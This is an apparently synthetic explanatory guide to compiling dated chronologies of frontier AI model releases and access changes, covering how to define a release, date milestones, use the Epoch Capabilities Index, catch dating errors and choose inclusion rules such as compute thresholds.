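# Capability-and-access chronologies of frontier AI: how to build a dated record of releases, and what it can and cannot show

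## What a capability-and-access chronology records and who uses it

A capability-and-access chronology is a dated table of AI models. For each model, it gives the date people outside the developer could first use it, some measure of how capable it was, and every later change in who could use it, along with the law, order or company decision behind the change. Analysts build these tables mostly for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their date, though some databases define the frontier by the computing power used in training instead. Analysts often turn the table into a heatmap, a coloured grid with developers down the side and months along the top, and use it to judge how fast AI advances and spreads.

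One model's history is enough to give an idea of the table. The developer, the model and the dates here are invented.

| Date | What happened | Kind of entry | Who can use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Alder Labs announces Heron 2 and publishes test scores | Note only | Alder's own staff |
| 18 March | Alder opens Heron 2 to twelve partner companies | Release | Staff and the twelve partners |
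| 9 April | Alder adds Heron 2 to its paid app and sells access to programmers | Access change | Any paying customer |
| 2 June | A government orders Alder to stop serving customers it has not vetted | Control event | Any paying customer |
| 5 June | Alder cuts off everyone who is not on an approved list | Access change | Approved organisations |
| 1 September | Alder gives notice that it will retire Heron 2 | Control event | Approved organisations |
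| 30 November | Alder shuts Heron 2 down | Access change | Nobody outside Alder |

A working table would also have a column for the source of each row and one for a capability score.

A release is the first time a specific model version becomes usable by people outside its developer. Heron 2's release date is therefore 18 March, although Alder's marketing department would probably give it as 9 April. An access state is who can use the model at a given time and by what route, and an access change is any move from one state to another after release. From 5 June the state is trusted access, which means that only users approved by the developer or a government can use the model. A control event is a dated law, order, licence decision or company decision that widens or narrows access. It gets its own row because the decision and its effect often have different dates, here three days apart in June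 and three months apart in the autumn. The announcement of 4 March gave nobody access, and it stays in the table only because readers often mistake an announcement for a release.

A list of release dates alone would mislead readers about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because it would not show that users lost access after the release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, dates the release to 9 June 2026. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, gives 1 July as the date users regained access.

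### Weights, access and names

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into setting those numbers, measured in floating-point operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) calls a model "large-scale" if its training took at least 10²³ operations, and "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Where a developer has not published the figure, Epoch AI estimates it and labels the estimate "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ operations could mean anything from about 3 ×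 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, a range wide enough to move a model in or out of the top ten.

Most people have only hosted access to a model, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user sends requests and gets back answers. They do this through an app or an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to send requests to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example of a model that users can reach only through a particular application, and Claude 4 as one that they can reach by API. When a model's weights are open, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, the public can download them and run the model on their own machines. People often call these models "open source", but that report uses "open-weight" because the developers usually withhold the training code and data.

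For a chronology, the main difference between hosted and open-weight models is that a developer can switch off hosted access but cannot recall downloaded weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can then close it. So a hosted model's rows can record access going back and forth, as Heron 2's do, while a row that reads "weights published" is close to final. Copies of the weights remain even if a later row records that the developer shut its own API for the model.

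A product or API name may not identify a single model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product whose underlying model changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and processes it by a hidden procedure, which may involve more than one language model and extra steps before and after. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the current offerings of eight developers against official documents. They found that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later put a different version, one less prone to repetition, behind the same API name. They also list two names that share one underlying model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Mythos has modified safety constraints and is restricted to certain users.

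A chronology tracks model versions and lists product names in a separate column. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights that a developer sells or publishes under one identifier. People compiling a chronology often have to work out the version because their sources omit it. Iacono audited 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and only seven gave a dated API snapshot or something similarly exact.

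### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Evidence of a model's capability usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark works badly over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that new models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Very hard tests fail to separate weak models. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. And an analyst can compare two models directly only if both took the same test, which is often not the case.

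Ho and colleagues got round this by linking benchmarks through models that had been scored on more than one. If models X and Y were both scored on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's two scores link the benchmarks, and X and Z can go on a common scale. They did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. The underlying idea, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams.

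The index rests on one equation, which Epoch AI gives as:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising towards 100% as capability increases above difficulty and falling towards zero as capability decreases below it. The slope α_b sets how steep the curve is.

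A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. It should score about 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with slope α_b, a model's ECI must rise by 2 ln 4 / α_b, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar strength well, but only over a short range of ECI.

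Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates, developers or training compute. This suits a chronology because the method does not assume that capabilities rise over time. The estimation is Bayesian and gives each model a range of plausible values. The published score is the mean of that range, and the 90% credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no interval.

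An ECI of 162 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons need the interval as well. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks earlier, has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals mostly overlap, so colouring the two models differently on a heatmap would be rash. The gap of more than 12 points between Fable 5 and GPT-5 is large enough to justify different colours. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, a measure of how long a task (in human working time) AI can complete.

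Ho and colleagues acknowledge that putting capability on a single scale is a simplification. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its field. Developers can also tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the index would understate how far those models trail closed ones.

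Epoch AI refits the whole index each time it adds models or results, so old scores drift a little, and a compiler who copies an ECI score into a chronology should record the date of copying. The index also requires at least four usable benchmark results per model, so a model that only a few partners can test may have no score. Such models are often the most important ones to place in a chronology of access.

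### Where the method comes from

Intelligence agencies have turned the old practice of listing events in order into a formal procedure. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson included chronologies and timelines in their 2010 handbook of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for putting an analyst's reasoning on paper so that colleagues can check it. A primer from the US Defense Intelligence Agency defines a chronology as a list of events in order and a timeline as a picture that shows the time between them. By those definitions, the table of Heron 2's history is a chronology, and a heatmap is similar to a timeline.

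The analyst lists each event with its date and source, then asks questions about the list. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) includes these questions in its selections from Heuer and Pherson, and several apply to AI models with little change. One is what caused a long gap between two events, and whether missing data could fill it. A developer that releases nothing for eight months may have built nothing, or it may be using a model internally that it has not released. Another is when the information became known, since a compiler may learn in June of a partner programme that began in March. A third is what happened outside the timeline that could have influenced the events on it.

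This pedigree is limited evidence that chronologies improve analysis. RAND reviewed the use of structured techniques in US intelligence and found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improve analysis. The good argument for a sourced chronology is more modest, which is that other people can find its mistakes.

The data come from another tradition, the research database. Epoch AI has catalogued over two thousand machine learning models and marks some as notable under written criteria, such as advancing the state of the art. Each record has bibliographic and training details and notes on the evidence. Because the collection is a catalogue of models, it naturally has one record per model, whereas a chronology may need seven rows for Heron 2 alone.

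Charts of release methods came closer to the access half of the table. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and plotted language models by release method and size over time. On those charts, closed and limited releases become more common after 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Solaiman says the charts are not exhaustive. They also show each system only by its original release method, whereas a chronology records later changes too. GPT-2 is listed as "staged", although anyone could download it by the time the paper appeared.

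### Who uses such a record, and for what

Epoch AI lists policymakers and journalists among the users of its data. Economists have also become heavy users. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how AI models lose their value, reconstructs which models customers could buy in any given week from monthly captures of the website of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation. The record covers 785 model versions from 64 developers.

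Other researchers need the record when a model becomes unavailable. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out to compare rule-breaking across successive versions of six model families. Before the study began, the researchers had to drop two of the chosen versions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Max, because the service they were using no longer offered either model. Both may still have been available elsewhere, so an entry for "retired" has to name the access route that closed.

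These users want different things from the table, but most of what they ask comes down to four questions.

1. How fast do releases come? The measure is release cadence, the time between successive releases, for one developer or for a group. It needs release dates and an inclusion rule, the written test that decides which releases count.
2. How fast does capability rise? This takes a score next to each date. Epoch AI approaches it by fitting straight lines through the ECI scores of models that were the best available when they came out.
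3. How fast does capability spread? Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to other developers, users and countries, and the lag is the time this takes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers one form of it, the distance between open-weight models and the leading closed ones. The access column is essential here, since a capability that twelve partner companies can use has not yet reached the public.
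4. Do controls change access? An analyst needs control events and access changes in separate rows to see whether anything moved after an order, and how soon. Even then the order of the rows settles less than it seems to. The Defense Intelligence Agency primer warns of exactly this pitfall, taking a later event to be the effect of an earlier one. Alder cut off its unvetted customers three days after the government told it to, and it might have been planning to do so anyway.

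## Defining one release and giving it a date

Before dating a release, whoever compiles the record has to decide what counts as one model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in three sizes: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 Pro followed on 7 October and GPT-5.1 on 13 November. Each runs at several reasoning settings, which control how much working the model does before it answers. Counting by family gives one entry, by release day three, by name five, and by setting about a dozen.

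A compiler who copies a published table can accidentally count one release several times. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores for models up to June 2026 has a separate row for each setting that someone tested. Claude Opus 4.6 has at least five rows, all with the same score of 155.55, so a chart that counted rows would count its release on 5 February 2026 at least five times.

The rows share a score because Epoch AI's index pools results, though only for models with the same name and release day. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses the best result on each benchmark, regardless of the reasoning setting or which company hosted the model for the test. Users on a cheaper setting may therefore get weaker performance than the published score suggests.

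### What goes in one row

The easiest rule is to follow the developer's naming. Epoch AI does this in its main database, where the key for each entry is the model's best-known name. Readers recognise the names, and the compiler doesn't have to guess what changed inside the model. But the number of models in the record then depends on the developer's marketing. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o for versions it released in May and November 2024 and in January and March 2025, so a compiler who gives GPT-4o a single row has to choose one of those dates.

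A record with one row per model also has to pick one score, which can mislead more than picking one date. Google published previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, May and June 2025 before the final release on 17 June. In an older Epoch AI table, whose newest models date from December 2025, the previews score 144.03, 142.55 and 146.18. If a compiler combines them into one row with the March date and the June score, Google appears to reach 146 ten weeks early.

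A stricter rule gives each fixed set of weights its own row. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model, so the compiler relies on the identifier that programmers use to request it. These identifiers often contain a date, but it isn't always the release date. The date in GPT-5's identifier matches its release, but Claude Opus 4.5's identifier ends in 20251101 and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. Relying on identifiers can also give one model two rows. Epoch AI files the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the final release under a single model, although they have different identifiers.

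The last common rule is to make one entry for each family of models released on the same day. An older manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, has a field for this. Reviewers typically used it to exclude a family's smaller models from statistical analysis, so that one architecture would not count several times. This is sensible for studying how model designs change, but it leaves too much out of a record of access, since the smaller models are often the ones people can afford. GPT-5 nano is about nine ECI points below GPT-5, and a reader may well want to know when that level of capability became cheap.

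The choice of rule has a large effect on the count:

| What the developer released | Developer's naming | Fixed weights | Same-day family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three previews and a final release, March to June 2025 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Four versions of GPT-4o, May 2024 to March 2025 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 at four reasoning settings, December 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
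| Total rows | 6 | 11 | 10 |

A chronology has one row for each fixed set of weights because anyone can merge rows later, but splitting them means doing the research again. This method also captures silent replacements, such as Xiaomi's change to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which would not appear in a table organised by name.

A compiler has to apply the same rule over time, whichever rule they pick, and published sources don't always do this. In the older Epoch AI table, the July and September 2025 versions of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, share one score of 140.37. In the later table they have separate scores, 140.42 and 141.04. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro also share a score in the older table, 152.03, and have separate scores in the later one, 153.75 and 154.72. Someone comparing the two tables would therefore count extra models even though none of them was released in between.

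### Four dates for one model

Once the unit is fixed, there is still more than one date to choose from. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a model of which groups a developer delays by holding a model back, recommends that release records track four milestones:

1. Announcement, when the developer makes the model public knowledge.
2. Hosted availability, when people can use the model on the developer's servers.
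3. Weight availability, when people can download it.
4. Deployment by a particular actor, such as a hospital or a national laboratory, when that actor can actually put the model to work.

A release, as defined earlier, is when a model first becomes available, either through a hosted service or as weights. Commey's list has no separate entry for limited access, so the row should also say who could use the model. Otherwise, giving twelve partners access to Heron 2 on 18 March looks the same as giving everyone access.

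For some models the first three dates coincide or nearly do. Commey compared five releases and found that Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all had downloadable weights on the day of their announcement. At the other extreme was GPT-2, whose largest weights came out 264 days after the announcement. (Commey picked the five to cover different release paths, so they can't tell anyone how common each path is.)

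GPT-2 also shows why the unit and the date have to match. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and immediately published the smallest of its four sizes, but held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. A row for the GPT-2 family would therefore list weights as available on the day of the announcement, while a row for the largest size would list them as available 264 days later. Both are correct, but a compiler who combines the family's date with the largest model's capability would date the release of that model almost nine months too early.

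Kimi K3 had a shorter gap. Moonshot AI announced it and opened it in its apps and API on 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model from everyone. It makes sense to enter the two dates as separate events, because the public could first use Kimi K3 on 16 July but could not run it independently until 27 July at the earliest.

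Commey's fourth milestone, the date an actor puts a model to use, is needed because the weights' publication date shows only the earliest this could happen. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, so for most people the download made little immediate difference. The fourth date differs for each actor, and usually nobody has published it. An exception is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which disclosed in July 2026 that it had used GLM 5.2 on its own machines to investigate a break-in, as Commey recounts. Z.ai had published GLM 5.2's weights on 16 June, so Hugging Face put the model to use between then and the end of July. Most chronologies will have to leave this field blank for most models, which is better than copying in the weight date.

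The gap between announcement and use matters most with the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and opened to users in April 2025. Epoch AI's table gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI defines the publication date as the date of "publication, announcement, or release", so that column mixes events that a chronology needs to keep separate.

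Using the wrong column can reverse the order of releases. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January 2025, after o3's publication date but before its version date. The wrong column can also change which model appears to lead. Epoch AI calculates that o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, had the top ECI score for 98 days from 17 December 2024, the second-longest lead since GPT-4's release. Since o3 scores higher than o1, dating o3 by its announcement would have cut that lead to three days.

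The version release date is the safer column for a chronology. The publication date can go in the announcement row if a source confirms that an announcement was made that day. The column heading isn't enough to establish this, because Epoch AI's tables can give different publication dates for the same version. For the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the older table gives 20 November 2024, while the later table gives 13 May 2024, the date of the first GPT-4o, 191 days earlier.

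### Finding the date

The first source to consult for a release date is the developer's own page, because the developer controls access. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the model was available "today" in the company's apps and API and promised the full weights by 27 July. The page is good evidence for the date of hosted access, but the compiler has to check whether Moonshot released the weights as promised.

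Archived captures come second. A capture is a saved copy of a web page from a known day, so it survives if the developer later edits or deletes the page. Two dated records can also show that an event happened between them. A capture of Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) from 25 July has a countdown with just under 45 hours left, but no weights. On 27 July the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to the published files, which total 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot had released them as promised). The weights therefore appeared within a period of about two days, and Moonshot's schedule makes 27 July the obvious date to enter. The 25 July capture also rules out the common shortcut of dating a model's weights from the first appearance of its download page, because the page existed before the weights were available.

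News reports are useful mainly as a check. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on 16 July, said Kimi K3 had been available for only hours. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* put the unveiling on 17 July. Time zones, the usual cause of a one-day conflict, probably don't explain this one. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also gives 16 July, and because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, a launch on the 16th in Beijing can't have fallen on the 17th in New York. The record should keep Moonshot's date and note the conflict. Scientific American also reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the unveiling, so a compiler who counts forward from the wrong day will misdate that event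 as well.

Some dates appear to conflict only because a source uses one label for two milestones. *Kimi K3*, the research firm SemiAnalysis' dashboard page on the model, labels both 16 July and 27 July as "released". Each date is correct for a different kind of access.

Checking thousands of models by hand is impractical. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) needed creation dates for more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, which recorded only when each model was tested. Puri wrote a program that searched the change history of each model's repository for the date its configuration file was first uploaded. For the well-known Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models, these dates matched the public announcements.

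The method has weaknesses, some of which Puri points out. A developer may upload a configuration file without having trained anything, or replace the weights in an existing repository. In Puri's example, a developer creates a model in September 2022, improves it in June 2023 and submits it for testing that September. The program would then attribute the improved score to the 2022 model. Puri thinks such cases are rare, because developers usually give a substantial revision its own name, but did not measure how often they happen. A developer can also prepare a repository in private and open it later, so the first upload would predate public availability. The method is a reasonable first pass for a large table, but the models that matter most to the argument still deserve a manual check.

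Sometimes a compiler can find only the month or year of a release. Epoch AI fills in a missing day with the 15th, and a missing month and day with 1 July. This rule appears in both its older and current guides. It is a fair compromise for long-run trends, because early and late errors tend to cancel out. A date can be off by up to 16 days if the day is missing, and by up to about six months if the month is missing. On a monthly heatmap, a filled-in day leaves the model in the right column, but a filled-in month puts it in July regardless of when it was released.

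The larger problem is that a filled date looks exactly like a real one. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5-Codex has a publication date of 15 September 2025, which is probably real because its version release date is the same. The June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a publication date of 15 June, a Sunday, but a version release date of 17 June. The 15 June date may well be filled, but the table doesn't show whether it is. Epoch AI's confidence labels cover training compute, parameters and training data, but not dates.

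A chronology can avoid this by storing the earliest and latest possible dates, along with the date to plot. It also needs a separate confidence field for dates. Four levels are enough: documented (the developer's own dated record), bracketed (dated evidence on either side), reported (someone else's account) and filled (an assumed day or month).

### Dating the scores

A correct release date should not change, but ECI scores change each time Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-5 nano's ECI rose from 139.77 in the older Epoch AI table to 140.85 in the later one, although the model did not improve. The 1.08-point difference is also small compared with the uncertainty interval in the older table, which runs from 135.31 to 142.12.

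Small shifts can still reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 152.87 to 152.03 in the older table but trails it by 150.71 to 153.75 in the later one. The top position changed too. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00 in the table that runs to June 2026, but Fable 5 is narrowly ahead in the September scores given earlier. The uncertainty intervals overlap in all these cases, so none of the rankings was secure. But a chart titled "the best model each month" has to name one model per month, and which one it names will depend on the day the compiler downloaded the data.

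A compiler can spot this by recording the date each score was read, but all the scores in one chart should also come from the same download. Epoch AI updates its public data file daily, as its *Database updates* explains, so it is worth keeping a copy. Adding new models from today's file to scores saved last winter will create differences that have nothing to do with the models.

Definitions change as well. The count of 41 benchmarks given earlier for the index is already out of date, and Epoch AI's automatically generated list now has 59. Epoch AI has also narrowed its "frontier" label from the top ten models by training compute to the top five. Its *Changelog* lists dated edits to its field definitions, including one to the frontier indicator in May 2025. A compiler who copies a label such as "frontier" should also record the definition in use at the time.

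### How errors surface

The search-marketing company DemandSphere launched a tracker of 40 frontier models from 14 providers on 9 April 2026. According to DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the company audited all the data the next day and corrected six release dates, more than 30 benchmark scores, three context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and four prices. It also blanked several scores that the developers had never published. By 12 April it had checked the exact release dates of all 42 models then in the tracker against official sources.

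Six of about 40 models had wrong dates, or roughly one in seven. One tracker can't establish a general error rate, but these errors are a reason to be cautious about unaudited tables. Outsiders can see them only because DemandSphere published its corrections. The audit also removed GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "legacy" models. That is reasonable for customers choosing a model today, but a chronology should keep its rows for old models.

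Comparing columns catches many errors. In Epoch AI's older table, one row for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 has a version release date of 5 September 2024, ten months before the publication date of Kimi K2 itself. Another row for the same version has 5 September 2025, so someone almost certainly typed the wrong year. Two dates exactly a year apart are also suspicious. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite has a publication date of 5 February 2024 and a version release date of 5 February 2025, although Google didn't publish the first Gemini 2.0 Flash until December 2024.

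These checks also flag correct entries. QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a version release date more than three months before the publication date of QwQ-32B because the preview came first. A person therefore has to look at each flagged row. Epoch AI's older guide has a sound routine for this. Whoever spots a mistake comments on the cell, gives reasons and, if possible, supplies a better value. A reviewer then corrects the entry or, if nobody can find the right value, marks it "Wrong" and leaves a note.

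### The minimum set of fields

The table below shows the fields a chronology needs, filled in for the publication of Kimi K3's weights. The hosted launch on 16 July would be a separate row with the same model version.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier | moonshotai/Kimi-K3 |
| Name and family | The developer's own terms | Kimi K3, Kimi family |
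| Developer | One standard spelling | Moonshot AI |
| Event | One of the four milestones, a later access change or a control event | Weight availability |
| Users affected | Who gained or lost access, and by what route | Anyone, by download |
| Earliest and latest date | The limits that the evidence allows | 25 July 2026; 27 July 2026 |
| Date to plot | One date, with the reason for choosing it | 27 July 2026, the developer's scheduled day |
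| Confidence in the date | Documented, bracketed, reported or filled | Bracketed |
| Sources | Links, saved copies and the day someone read them | Hugging Face capture, Willison's post |
| Capability score | The value, its interval, the test setting and the day someone read it | Blank until someone copies a score |
| Corrections | The old value, the new value, the date and the reason | None |

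## Deciding which releases count as significant

A full chronology has too many models for one chart. Epoch AI's database, which goes back to 1950, listed 3,545 on 13 June 2026. Plotting only the important ones requires an inclusion rule, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than errors in the data do. Published tallies of releases up to mid-2026 range from 44 to 375.

Most rules for identifying significant releases are based on measures of training compute, benchmark results, citations, users or cost. Others rely on the developer's own label or an expert's judgement. Every rule includes some releases that hardly mattered and misses some important ones.

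### Training compute

The easiest rule to state is that a model counts as significant if its training took more than a fixed number of operations. Anyone with the compute figure gets the same answer, which is useful in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, compares this with the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a now-revoked US executive order.

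Training compute is hard to establish because many developers don't publish it. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and inferred the compute of several from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

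Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each out in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a compiler who relied on it would wrongly include the model in a list of those above 10²⁵. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ but can't confidently rule out. Adding them would make the list two thirds longer.

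Even with perfect figures, the rule would include some odd models. The 33 include Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, which neither of the flagship tallies discussed below covers. They also include Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made the entry, so there was no release to count. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exclude it. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index lists it as a state-of-the-art reasoning model in September 2024, with a score more than six points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

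Reasoning models like o1-mini get part of their ability from computation done while answering, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or samples many answers. This problem grew as developers changed how they spent their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A chart based on training compute would show little progress in that period, even though models were improving.

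A fixed threshold also gets easier to pass every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also forecast how many models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Because that threshold rises as the largest run grows, the median forecast was only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

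The moving rule suits a chart of frontier releases, while the fixed rule suits a question such as how many developers can now train a model that only one could train in 2023. Epoch AI's "frontier" label is another moving rule, based on a model's rank by training compute at release. The number of models that get the label varies from year to year. If nobody trains a model large enough to enter the top ranks, no new model gets it, and if several developers scale up together, many do. The label also depends on complete data, because the discovery of a large older model can push a later one out of the top ranks.

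A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It counted only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 counted as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

Both forecasts are hard to check because the public count is out of date. Epoch AI's list of 33 models stops in mid-2025, before GPT-5, and only two entries, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. The true totals are almost certainly higher now. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 130 times the EU threshold. Even if this one forum writer's estimate is ten times too high, the largest models would still be at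 about 13 times the threshold.

The AI Act may eventually produce a better count. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. But a model can cross the threshold during training, so the notification date can't be used as the release date. The threshold may also change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and notes that the Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them.

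### Benchmark records

A benchmark rule counts a release if the model had the best score of any released model at the time. This is the natural choice for measuring how fast the best available capability improves, because a model's size and marketing don't affect whether its release counts.

The rule is only as reliable as the benchmark it uses. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test mentioned earlier, is still widely cited. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the leading system had reached 97% on it by 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using the test that February because test questions or answers had got into training data, a problem known as contamination. Under a simple record rule, a model that scored 97.1% would still count as a significant release.

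A broad index such as the ECI avoids dependence on one test but does not solve the problem of near-ties. For instance, if the data the compiler downloads happen to put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 does not count as having set a record and is left off the chart.

Rules that count only record-setting releases also leave out most open-weight and low-cost models, which usually trail the leader. This matters little in a study of the frontier alone, but it makes the record unusable for studying diffusion. To find out when a capability became available to anyone with enough hardware, a researcher needs the open-weight models that reached it after the leader did.

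### Epoch AI's notability criteria

Epoch AI combines several tests, and many other people's charts inherit its choices. To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation and a learning component, and somebody must actually have trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it passes any one of these:

| Test | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Citations | More than 5,000 |
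| Training cost | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Users | More than one million a month |
| State of the art | Good reason to think it was the best at a task of genuine interest |
| Historical significance | Importance equivalent to the tests above |
| Staff discretion | Notability at least as great as the tests above require |

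The usual evidence for "state of the art" is a result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark qualifies if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or is a key result of a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can accept other evidence, such as a good study of user preferences. They did so for the weather model GraphCast, which researchers had compared with its rivals on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark.

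This test is useful because it catches models like GraphCast, which a list of the largest or most popular models would probably miss. But "a task of genuine interest" is a broad criterion. A notable model may be the best in the world at one narrow job and nowhere near the frontier of general capability, so a chart of notable models doesn't show only frontier models.

Epoch AI has published two thresholds for the citation test, 5,000 citations in its documentation and 1,000 on its dataset page. Its changelog has only three entries, the last from July 2025, and none mentions citations. Kumar and Manning quoted the threshold as 1,000 in April 2025, so 5,000 is probably the newer figure. The dataset page also refers readers to the documentation for details of the criteria. A compiler should therefore use 5,000 and record where it came from. The lower figure is still in circulation, since it appears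 on a version of the dataset page that counts more than 3,600 models and so almost certainly dates from after 13 June 2026.

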